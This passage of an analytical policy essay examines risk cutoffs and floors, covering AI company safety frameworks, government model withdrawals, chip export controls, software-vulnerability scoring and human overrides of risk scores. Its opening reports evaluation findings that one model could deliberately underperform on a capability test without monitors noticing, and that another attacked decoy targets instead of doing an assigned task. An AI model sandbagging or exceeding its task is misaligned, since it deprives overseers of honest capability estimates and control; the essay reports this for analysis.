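The resulting restrictions were partial. The public could use Astra, but OpenAI at first limited its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. Monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned its safeguards might mistakenly block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

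Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who made ten independent attempts, each with the same chance of success, would still succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI needs the other filters it has behind the model's own refusals.

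OpenAI also tested whether its models would attack decoy targets instead of doing a difficult assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers told Astra to perform badly on purpose in a capability test, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules overall. Still, a capability threshold cannot trigger anything if a model hides the capability, so the 2025 framework tells evaluators to use a cautious upper estimate if they cannot get an honest performance.

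Safeguards for biology have produced many false alarms. At first, Fable 5 passed many harmless biology questions to a weaker model along with the risky ones. An update in August 2026 reduced these transfers by about 85% in testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Many of the questions no longer transferred were everyday ones about symptoms or laboratory results. The threshold had not changed, so most of the false alarms came from how Anthropic had built the safeguards. Whether the update was worthwhile also depends on how many additional dangerous questions now get an answer.

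### How binding a self-imposed floor is

A company that sets its own restriction floor can also change it. On May 14, 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer had to cover attacks by sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On May 26, 2026, shortly before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold, saying that the new wording tracked the danger better. Neither change proves bad faith, and Anthropic publishes marked-up versions so outsiders can compare the texts. But a floor restrains a company less if the company can revise it just before applying it.

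The largest change came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, the new version separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends to the industry. hugobowne's *Section 2*, notes on the first model assessed under the new rules, describes less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. The policy thus moved away from floors and towards holistic judgement.

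In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate. Any company has that freedom, whereas a commitment to pause applies even when the company would rather continue. Critics cited the February decision in a November 2026 statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

The best argument for dropping such a commitment is that a pause by one company does little good if its rivals carry on. OpenAI's framework already allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more protective than the rival. These conditions prevent OpenAI from doing this quietly, but they also make the floor depend on the behaviour of a less careful company, so competitive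 pressure would lower it when the public most needs it.

Although some revisions have weakened Anthropic's policy, the April 2026 version lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' documents on 65 criteria, many borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, for the framework that preceded its February 2026 rewrite, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted the best practices found across the group would have scored 54%, so the strictness of the criteria does not fully explain the low scores.

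All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development, and often left unclear who had the final say. The scores measure written promises, and a company may behave better or worse than it promised. But an outsider cannot show that a company has broken a promise if the wording permits almost anything.

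Law can make these promises more binding. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. That sum is small for the leading companies, and the rule gives them a reason to promise less. OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and uses the *Preparedness Framework* partly for practices that go beyond the law. It is therefore uncertain whether OpenAI would be fined for ignoring a halt that it promised only in the *Preparedness Framework*.

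### A withdrawal without published criteria

Governments can override a company's judgement. In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework for government examination of top AI models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not require a licence. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card* records the suspension of both, so the export controls affected the safeguarded public version as well as the restricted one.

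Anthropic restored the models on July 1, after 19 days. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) recounts these events and concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

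Discretion lets officials act on threats that they cannot disclose, respond to dangers that no company's threshold describes, and intervene when a company has judged its own model too leniently. But without published criteria, other developers cannot tell what would lead to a withdrawal or which safeguards would prevent one, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat similar models alike. Even a vague company framework gives critics a text to compare with the company's conduct.

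### If–then rules for biological tools

Researchers at RAND have developed if–then rules of the kind that the Paris workshop on AI and biosecurity recommended. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee et al., 2026) links several hazardous capabilities of these tools to particular policy responses, some of which policymakers can take before any tool reaches the threshold. Lee and colleagues argue that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in such tools, and that current rules cannot respond to new dangers in near real time.

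The approach resembles the AI companies' frameworks, but it is meant for policymakers as well as developers. The rules would be binding only if a government adopted them. A developer could not then lower the threshold to suit its next product. A published list of triggers would also give developers the warning that Anthropic lacked in June.

Biological tools need different safeguards from chatbots. OpenAI can filter Astra's answers because the model runs on computers the company controls. But most tools that the Global Risk Index rated Red are open source, so their developers lose control of them after release. Safeguards for these tools have to apply either before release or at a later step towards making a weapon.

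Suppose tests showed that a program could design proteins that DNA companies' screening software would miss. A rule might require controlled access to the next version and an immediate update to the screening software. The update would help even if thousands of people had already downloaded the program, but controlled access would protect only against the new version.

Capability thresholds also require somebody to test the tools. OpenAI can pay specialists to spend weeks examining one model, but a university group that writes a protein-design program may have no safety staff. The thresholds will miss dangerous tools unless a funder, government or outside laboratory pays for the testing.

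## How binding cutoffs have worked in chip export controls and software security

Chip export controls and software security have long used binding cutoffs. US export rules restrict sales of AI chips above a stated performance level, and security standards require companies and government agencies to fix software flaws above a stated severity. Both work much like a restriction floor, because exceeding the cutoff triggers a required action unless somebody has the power to override it.

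These cutoffs also differ from harm scoring. Chip limits apply to performance, which officials use as a proxy for the danger of what a rival state might do with the chip. Anyone can calculate performance from a data sheet, but the manufacturer chooses what goes on it. Scores for software flaws do rate possible harm on several dimensions, as the D-Score does, but a high score requires people to repair the flaw rather than keep it secret, so a false alarm wastes labour without holding back knowledge. Security companies can also see which flaws attackers use, so researchers can test these cutoffs against actual attacks.

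### The first chip limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, announced its first limits on AI chips on October 7, 2022. A chip needed a licence for China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and its processing performance reached 4,800. That figure is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) records that officials would review most applications under a "presumption of denial". This was in effect a floor with an override, since officials would normally refuse but could make exceptions.

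Nvidia's A100 chip met both conditions, with a performance of 4,992 and a transfer speed of 600 gigabytes per second. For Chinese customers, Nvidia made the A800, which calculated just as fast but transferred data at only 400 gigabytes per second. It did the same with its next chip, the H100. The Chinese version, the H800, had a performance more than three times the rule's threshold. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia designed its China chips around the transfer-speed limit.

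In the earlier journal example, a second condition made the floor more precise by sparing some harmless manuscripts. But a second condition also gives a company that can redesign its product another way to avoid the rule. Nvidia could avoid it by falling short on either measure, and did so without reducing its chips' calculating speed.

### The second limits and the H20

BIS closed this gap a year later with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new rule replaced transfer speed with performance density, a chip's processing performance divided by its area in square millimetres. BIS said the density limit would "preempt future workarounds". Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* explains that a buyer could otherwise have combined many smaller chips to match a restricted one. Export Compliance Daily gives the figures.

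| Processing performance | Performance density | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence required |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence required |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Exporter notifies BIS |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Exporter notifies BIS |

A chip with a performance of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 6. If a manufacturer divided it into three equal chips, each would have a performance of 1,600 and the same density, and would still need a licence. Four equal chips would not need one, but the buyer would have to connect more of them. The two lower rows covered data-centre chips just below the limits. Once notified of a sale, officials had 25 days to decide whether it could proceed without a licence.

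Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a performance of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, which put it just outside both notification bands. It had only 15% of the H100's processing performance, so a customer needed nearly seven H20s to do the same amount of arithmetic. The second set of limits therefore restricted computing power much more than the first, even though Nvidia designed just as closely to both sets.

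But the H20 could read its memory faster than the H100, at 4 terabytes per second against about 3.35, and the new limits did not measure this. Memory speed matters especially when a trained model is answering questions, because the chip must keep fetching the model's weights. As AI companies used more of their computing to run models, a limit based on arithmetic reflected less of a chip's value. The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025).

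### From presumed denial to case-by-case licences

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee, JD Supra reports. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15, 2026. Under the revision, officials review applications case by case if a chip's processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

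The H200 has a performance of about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 limit, and the MI325X about 20,900. Nvidia had twice designed chips to fit the earlier limits, so officials based the new limit on existing chips and added a memory measure, which the earlier rules lacked. They also made another redesign harder by accepting only chips already on sale in the United States and requiring exporters to explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch.

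An exporter must also keep sales of the chip to China and Macau to no more than half the number shipped to American customers, and those sales may not delay American orders. The buyer must screen its own customers to keep out prohibited users, and an independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment. If the exporter does not provide the required certification, or the chip reaches either technical limit, the presumption of denial returns, and officials normally refuse the application instead of judging it individually.

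The main advantage of this system is that officials can consider who the buyer is and limit how many chips it gets, neither of which a performance limit allows. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued in the bureau's announcement that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology".

Case-by-case review also takes time. Six months after the rule appeared, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200 to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Chinese officials caused part of the delay. Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August depended on China's own case-by-case import licences (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

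Case-by-case licensing also gives companies more decisions to influence. The January change followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Companies can lobby over a cutoff too, as Huang did, but the government has to publish the new number, while pressure over a single licence can stay hidden.

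The licensing decisions became public only because the chairman of a congressional committee used a special legal power to release them. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868 (about 26%), though the rest may include pending requests. The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) adds that some buyers joined the list only after BIS had approved their licences, so those approvals may not have been failures of review.

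EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) dates the approvals from December 2025 to May 2026. If that is right, officials approved the first sales before the January rule replaced the presumption of denial, so a strong default did not bind them once the president had announced a different policy.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

Chinese companies could also get around the limits without a new chip, by renting chips abroad that they could not legally import. BIS had advised in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

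BIS restricted remote access to chips on November 19, 2026, more than four years after the first chip limits. Its stated aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides companies based in China with more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H200s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule also extends licensing to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, and gives existing data centres 90 days to obtain a licence.

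Linked data centres count as one, and the law firm advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This ordinary legal advice suggests that companies may soon design data centres around the new cutoff, as Nvidia designed chips around the old ones.

As of early December 2026, the case-by-case policy for the H200 and similar chips stands, but Nvidia is not using it. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason, Reuters reported.

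### A severity score for software flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains it. In version 3.1, the basic score for a flaw that affects only the faulty component is

score = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *i*)(1 − *a*)] + 8.22 × *v* × *x* × *p* × *u*,

rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. The first part measures damage. *c*, *i* and *a* stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0, 0.22 or 0.56. The second part measures how easy an attack is. It depends on where the attacker must be (*v*), how complex the attack is (*x*), what account privileges it needs (*p*) and whether a user must help (*u*). A separate rule gives a score of 0 to any flaw that does no damage.

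Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014 in widely used encryption software, let anyone on the internet read passwords and secret keys from a server's memory. It gets 0.56 for confidentiality, 0 for the other two losses and the highest rating for every aspect of ease. The loss and ease parts come to about 3.60 and 3.89, giving a score of 7.5. If the attacker had needed an ordinary user account, *p* would fall from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score to 6.5, so a rule that requires repairs at 7 or above would not apply.

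People often disagree about such ratings and even change their own. In a study led by Julia Wunder, 59 CVSS users rated the same flaws a second time, and 68% gave different severity ratings. The score also depends on the version of the formula. Heartbleed scored only 5.0 under version 2, which was in use when the flaw came to light, so a cutoff of 7 would have missed one of the most serious flaws of the decade.

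The payment-card industry uses a lower cutoff. Its security standard requires companies that handle card data to have outside firms scan their internet-facing systems every three months, and a flaw that scores 4.0 or more normally fails the scan. Some flaws cause a failure regardless of score, including those that let an attacker insert commands into a database through a web form, while flaws that only let an attacker crash the system never do.

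The exemption shows why the general score was not enough. The formula treats a loss of availability like a loss of confidentiality, so a flaw as easy to exploit as Heartbleed that only crashed the server would also score 7.5. The card industry mainly wants to stop thieves from reading card numbers, which a crash does not reveal. A company can also dispute a failed scan, and the scanning firm decides whether the company's evidence is good enough.

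The US government made severity ratings binding on its own agencies. A 2019 directive from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave federal civilian agencies 15 days to fix flaws rated critical in their internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix those rated high.

### Fixing everything at 7 or above

FIRST also maintains the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which uses machine learning to estimate the probability that attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days. To compare EPSS with CVSS, FIRST took 139,473 flaws that were public on October 1, 2023 and found that attackers used 3,852 of them (2.8%) over the following 30 days.

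| Rule | Flaws to repair | Share of exploited flaws covered | Share of repairs that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or above | 80,024 | 82% | 4% |
| EPSS probability of 10% or above | 3,735 | 63% | 65% |

The CVSS rule covered most of the exploited flaws mainly because it covered most flaws. An organisation that repaired the same number at random would have covered 57% of the exploited ones, and 2.8% of its repairs would have been needed. The share of needed repairs under the CVSS rule was only about 1.4 times as high.

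EPSS required less than a twentieth as many repairs as the CVSS rule but missed about 1,400 exploited flaws, twice as many. An organisation most concerned about missing exploited flaws could lower the EPSS cutoff and make more repairs. The comparison probably overstates EPSS's advantage somewhat, because the EPSS model is trained on the same kind of attack records that FIRST used to test it. The test also treats a flaw as unexploited if nobody detected an attack on it. Even so, the difference between 4% and 65% is too large for these problems to explain easily.

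Few organisations could have followed the CVSS rule. Research by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute found that a typical organisation repairs only about one in ten of its open flaws in a month. If the rule requires repairs for 57% of flaws, staff still have to choose which to fix first, and the rule gives them little help. This is the same base-rate problem described in the discussion of floors, but here the false alarms have been counted.

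### A list of exploited flaws and a decision tree

In November 2021 CISA issued a directive that based repair deadlines on evidence of attacks instead of severity. It created a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which began with about 290 entries. To be listed, a flaw must have an official identification number, reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and a clear remedy. Agencies normally had two weeks to repair a listed flaw, or six months if its identification number dated from before 2021. The directive did not immediately replace the earlier deadlines for flaws with critical and high severity scores.

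CISA's reasons resembled the EPSS findings. Attackers had used fewer than 4% of known flaws, and some damaging attacks had combined several flaws, including ones with medium or low scores. Of the flaws attackers did use, they used half within two days of disclosure, so a deadline of 15 or 30 days came too late to protect agencies from many of the worst ones.

A list based on past attacks has few false alarms, but a flaw can be added only after someone has been attacked. That is tolerable when an attack on one organisation warns thousands of others. Such a list would be a poor way to control pathogen research, where the first misuse might be the catastrophe reviewers are trying to prevent.

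Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, working with CISA, designed an alternative that also looks ahead. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, or SSVC, replaces the formula with a decision tree. In CISA's version, an analyst asks four questions in order:

1. Are attackers using the flaw, has somebody published a way to use it, or neither?
2. Could an attacker automate the attack?
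3. Would it give the attacker partial or total control?
4. Would the effect on the organisation's work and on public well-being be low, medium or high?

The answers can form 36 combinations, each leading to one of four outcomes. The least urgent, Track, means repairing the flaw on the ordinary schedule, and the most urgent, Act, means repairing it as soon as possible with the leadership's involvement. Only a flaw that attackers already use can reach Act. Other flaws can reach at most the second most urgent outcome, however much damage they could do.

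The tree does no arithmetic with ranks, which some of the same Carnegie Mellon researchers had criticised CVSS for doing. Anyone can follow a decision through four answers, while few people could explain why a flaw scored 6.5. The designers still had to choose an outcome for each of the 36 combinations of answers, so the tree contains value judgements, as a formula's weights do. But a critic can dispute the outcome of one combination, and the designers can change it without affecting the other 35. The method becomes unwieldy as questions are added, since four more with three answers each would produce 2,916 combinations.

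### How cutoffs go wrong

Nvidia's redesigns were legal, public and easy to measure. Similar changes to a research paper would be harder to detect. An author could leave out one detail to lower the ease-of-misuse rating from 3 to 2, then publish that detail separately a year later. If the omission made misuse harder, the cutoff would have worked, as it partly did with the H20. If it only changed the rating, the result would be closer to the A800. A reviewer can tell these cases apart only by assessing what an attacker could still do, which the score was meant to measure.

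A proxy can also fail to match the danger when nobody is trying to evade it. The US government once defined the AI models of most concern partly by size. NTIA, a US telecommunications agency, points out in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* that people make sexual abuse imagery with models well below the definition's threshold of 10 billion parameters. The 2023 chip limits were instead too broad. CSET notes that they covered powerful gaming chips as well as the chips needed to train the most advanced AI.

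Even a good cutoff becomes outdated if it sets a fixed performance limit on a product that improves every year, because the limit becomes stricter without anyone deciding that it should. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as the first personal computer that the US government had classified as a weapon, because it was fast enough to fall under export controls on supercomputers. The government raised the limit soon afterwards. It later replaced the performance measure, and in 2007 BIS was still publishing corrections to the rule that introduced the new one (*Additional Corrections to the Rule That Implemented the New Formula*, 2007).

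The case for keeping such crude lines is that companies can plan around them and officials can enforce them. A chip designer can tell whether a product needs a licence before spending money on it, and a customs officer can check the answer against a test result. Nvidia lost that certainty in April 2025, when the government restricted its H20 chip even though it complied with the published limits. The company took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. Officials may have been right about the chip, but a manufacturer that cannot rely on the published limits has less reason to design a weaker product to meet them.

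Binding deadlines also seem to change behaviour. Bitsight, which measures organisations' security from outside, reported in 2024 that US federal agencies were 56% more likely than other organisations to repair catalogued flaws by CISA's deadlines. Any organisation could read the list for free, but only federal agencies had to follow it. Federal agencies also differ from private companies in other ways, so the directive may not explain the whole gap.

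## Ways of combining a floor with expert review

An institution that reviews dual-use work can combine a rule with expert judgement in four main ways. In triage, the score settles the clearest cases and experts decide the rest. A one-way floor lets experts add to the restrictions the score requires but not remove any. A liftable floor applies by default, but a separate body can set it aside if it gives written reasons. With separate ratings, experts score each harm dimension independently and a rule turns their scores into a decision. Chip export rules and card-security standards also set a cutoff and let somebody depart from it.

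Manuscript A, from the earlier journal example, shows how these designs differ. It scores 4 for severity and 1, 1 and 0 on the other dimensions. Its total of 6 is below the journal's cutoff of 8, but a severity floor would limit access to it. For triage, suppose the journal publishes anything with a total below 6, limits access at 10 or above, and sends everything in between to its experts. Manuscript A would then go to the experts.

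| Design | Who has discretion | Error it mainly guards against | Result for manuscript A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Experts, for middling scores only | Mistakes in borderline cases | Experts decide freely |
| One-way floor | Experts, but only to be stricter | Misses | At least limited access |
| Liftable floor | A separate body | Misses, with a remedy for false alarms | Limited access unless the body grants an exception |
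| Separate ratings | Experts over the ratings, designers over the rule | Inconsistent weighing of the same facts | Full publication if only the total counts, limited access if the rule includes the severity floor |

If the editors learned that publishing the whole paper would help vaccine makers, experts could clear it under triage, and a separate body could lift the floor. A one-way floor would still limit access. Separate ratings would stay the same, because no dimension measures benefits.

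Suppose instead that a reviewer notices a published method that makes the attack much easier. Every design can respond. Experts can limit access under triage or withhold the paper under a one-way floor, and a separate body can refuse an exception. Raters can raise the ease-of-misuse score from 1 to 3, which brings the total to 8. The designs therefore differ mainly in how they treat reasons for leniency.

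### Letting the score sort the cases

Triage reserves expert time for the cases that need it, but the amount saved depends on the width of the middle band. Totals from 6 to 9 cover 313 of the 625 possible combinations of ratings. Experts have full discretion, but only inside the band, so an author can avoid expert review by getting a score lowered to just below it. If manuscript A's authors persuaded the rater to lower accessibility from 1 to 0, the journal would publish a paper with the maximum severity rating that no expert had read. Sending every paper with a severity of 4 to the experts would prevent this.

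RAND's planned Risk Index Observatory is a form of triage in which a language model will screen biological AI tools before experts review them. The system will eventually search the web for new tools in near-real time. Some filter of this kind is necessary because the earlier Global Risk Index fully assessed only about one in twenty of the tools it identified.

The language model might give a hazardous tool such a low priority that no expert ever examines it. A developer could encourage this by writing a bland description. Random checks would help reveal such mistakes. If the model set aside 900 tools, 9 of them dangerous, experts who examined a random 90 would have about a 61% chance of finding at least one dangerous tool. RAND intends to publish summaries but reserve detailed assessments for trusted government audiences. That makes it harder for developers to learn how to avoid review,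 but also harder for outsiders to spot errors.

### Letting experts only add restrictions

A one-way floor still depends on experts to notice when the minimum is too low. Experience in Spain suggests that people who can be stricter than a score may seldom do so. The interior ministry's VioGén system scores the risk that a woman will suffer further violence from a partner or former partner, and links each risk level to protective measures. Police officers can raise the score by hand, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

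The scores are not accurate enough for that to be reassuring. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), 8% of women scored as negligible risk and 14% of those scored as low risk reported further harm. The New York Times found that in a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the victims had received one of those two scores. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) gives the figure as 55 of 247, but 247 is the number of women killed after an assessment since 2007, and the review covered only 98 of them.

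Sanz Gallardo attributes the officers' deference partly to anchoring, or judging against the first figure one sees, and partly to heavy workloads. In 2025 the ministry abolished the "no risk" level, which in effect raised the floor for every woman. This makes sense if officers rarely correct scores that are too low.

Experts can also get around a one-way floor by lowering the rating. A reviewer who thinks manuscript A should appear in full can give it a 3 for severity instead of a 4. The journal would then have a record of a lower score, not an exception, so nobody could later count the exceptions or check whether they were wise.

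### Letting a separate body lift the floor

If a floor can be lifted, a reviewer who favors publication can argue for it openly. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a similar arrangement to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool gives each report a score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child will have to leave home is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and hotline staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

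For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff had heard the call and could look at the family's records, so they could have noticed what the tool had missed. The errors were often small, and a "wrong" score was one that differed from what the tool should have calculated, regardless of what later happened to the child. The study is therefore good evidence that informed people can catch a faulty calculation, but weaker evidence that they can tell when a correctly calculated score is misleading.

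Greene and colleagues suggest finding such defaults by looking for measures that reviewers already agree on. In their study, participants recommended better security for the psilocybin project more than 80% of the time. Projects involving psychoactive compounds could therefore have stricter security by default, perhaps with the option for researchers to apply for an exception. One student project is weak evidence for a rule, but reviewers could test the same idea on other kinds of work.

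A review body that can only waive mandatory restrictions cannot restrict dangerous items that score below the floor. Halstead explains in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that the European Union's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, but also allows models below that threshold to qualify. This matters because computing power may be a poor guide to how dangerous a biological tool is.

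Exceptions can also become routine. US officials appear to have approved the first H200 chip sales to China while a presumption of denial was still in force. The body that grants exceptions to a floor should therefore not answer to anyone who gains from approval, and it should publish how many it grants.

### What happens when officers override a score

Criminal-justice agencies can test overrides because they know who was arrested again. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) covers 259,571 people under US federal supervision. A tool rated each person on 15 factors and assigned one of four risk levels. Probation officers changed the level for 10.6% of people, nearly always raising it.

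The researchers then checked for arrests over the next two years. The table covers only people whose level an officer had changed, and gives the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Reason for the override | People | Tool's original level | Officer's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction for a sex offence | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policy reasons, such as persistent violence | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
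| Officer's own judgement | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The sex-offence override worked much like a restriction floor, since one fact about a person could outweigh the whole score. It put 93% of the sex-offence group in the highest level, so the levels could hardly distinguish among them, which made a result near 0.5 almost inevitable. The group's arrest rate is more informative. Within two years, 13.6% of them were arrested, compared with 18.9% of everyone in the study. By that measure, the highest level was too strict for most of them. But the measure counts a minor offence the same as a grave one, and a severity floor is meant to prevent rare, grave harm.

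Closer supervision might also have prevented some arrests, which would make the officers' decisions look worse than they were. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall arrest rate was 15.0% under both sets of levels. But both sets describe the same people, so the rates would match even if supervision had prevented many arrests. Restriction distorts the record in dual-use review in the same way, because it can prevent the harm that reviewers predicted.

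Still, other studies also suggest that overrides make risk levels less accurate. In a Canadian study that Cohen and colleagues review, 144 of 237 overrides lowered the risk level, and accuracy fell there too. Among 11,008 young people in Ohio, accuracy declined, but not by a statistically significant amount. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* found that levels adjusted by professionals generally predicted reoffending less well than unadjusted ones.

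One reason may be double counting. More than half of the reasons federal officers gave for discretionary overrides concerned factors the tool already measured, such as drug problems and criminal history. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* describes judges who similarly gave criminal history more weight than the tool did. Federal officers had to justify these overrides in writing and get a supervisor's approval, so these requirements are not enough to prevent double counting. A dual-use body could also require anyone seeking an exception to name a relevant fact the score leaves out.

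Some people override algorithmic recommendations well. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges deciding whom to release before trial in a large US city. Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed court or committed a crime if released. But the court assigned cases almost at random, so the researchers could use results from lenient judges to estimate what would have happened if stricter judges had released more people. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate to separate skill from strictness.

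Overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, apparently by making good use of information it lacked. In a survey, these judges gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances. The weaker judges were more likely to overreact to shocking but uninformative events, such as the arrest of a different defendant for a serious violent crime.

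A journal could not identify its best reviewers this way, because the method depends on observing misconduct by people judges release. If nobody detects an attack based on any published paper, lenient and strict reviewers have identical records. Overriding an untested harm score might also lose less accuracy than overriding a criminal-justice tool.

Evidence about how people respond to recommendations is easier to apply. In Kentucky, Albright found that judges' bail decisions changed when an algorithm's recommendations changed, even though its risk predictions stayed the same. Two journals that give a paper the same harm score could likewise make different decisions if one labels a score of 4 "for information" and the other "restrict unless excused".

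### Collecting the ratings

Separate ratings let experts judge the facts and leave designers to decide how much each fact should count. Greene and colleagues point out that reviewers may also differ in how much risk they tolerate. They cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which sets a risk limit that it assumes is low enough for virtually everyone to accept, then requires whatever safety measures are needed to keep risk below that limit. They concede that misuse is much harder to model than a reactor accident, but with a shared limit, reviewers could at least tell whether they disagree about how great the danger is or about how much of it to accept.

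Raters should score a case alone before they discuss it, in line with the private reflection that Greene and colleagues recommend. They should also score it before they see a calculated total or a colleague's score. They can revise their scores after the discussion, but the journal should keep the originals so it can measure how much the raters disagreed.

Past cases can make written anchors more useful. The anchor for a severity score of 4 might describe the kind of harm that deserves it, then summarise two earlier papers that scored 4 and one that narrowly missed. Greene and colleagues would also give reviewers facts that mattered in earlier assessments, such as how often similar projects succeed and roughly how many people know a technique. These facts could reduce disagreement that comes from ignorance, though an old case can mislead reviewers if defences have changed since.

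Experts who know the formula can choose scores that produce the decision they want. Taking the higher score when raters differ stops one lenient rater from preventing the floor from applying, but lets one alarmist trigger it. Suppose, as before, that 100 manuscripts deserve a severity of 3 and 10 deserve a 4, and that each rater scores 10% of each group a level too high and 10% a level too low. If the raters' errors are independent, the results are as follows.

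| Severity rating used | Correctly restricted, out of 10 | Wrongly restricted, out of 100 |
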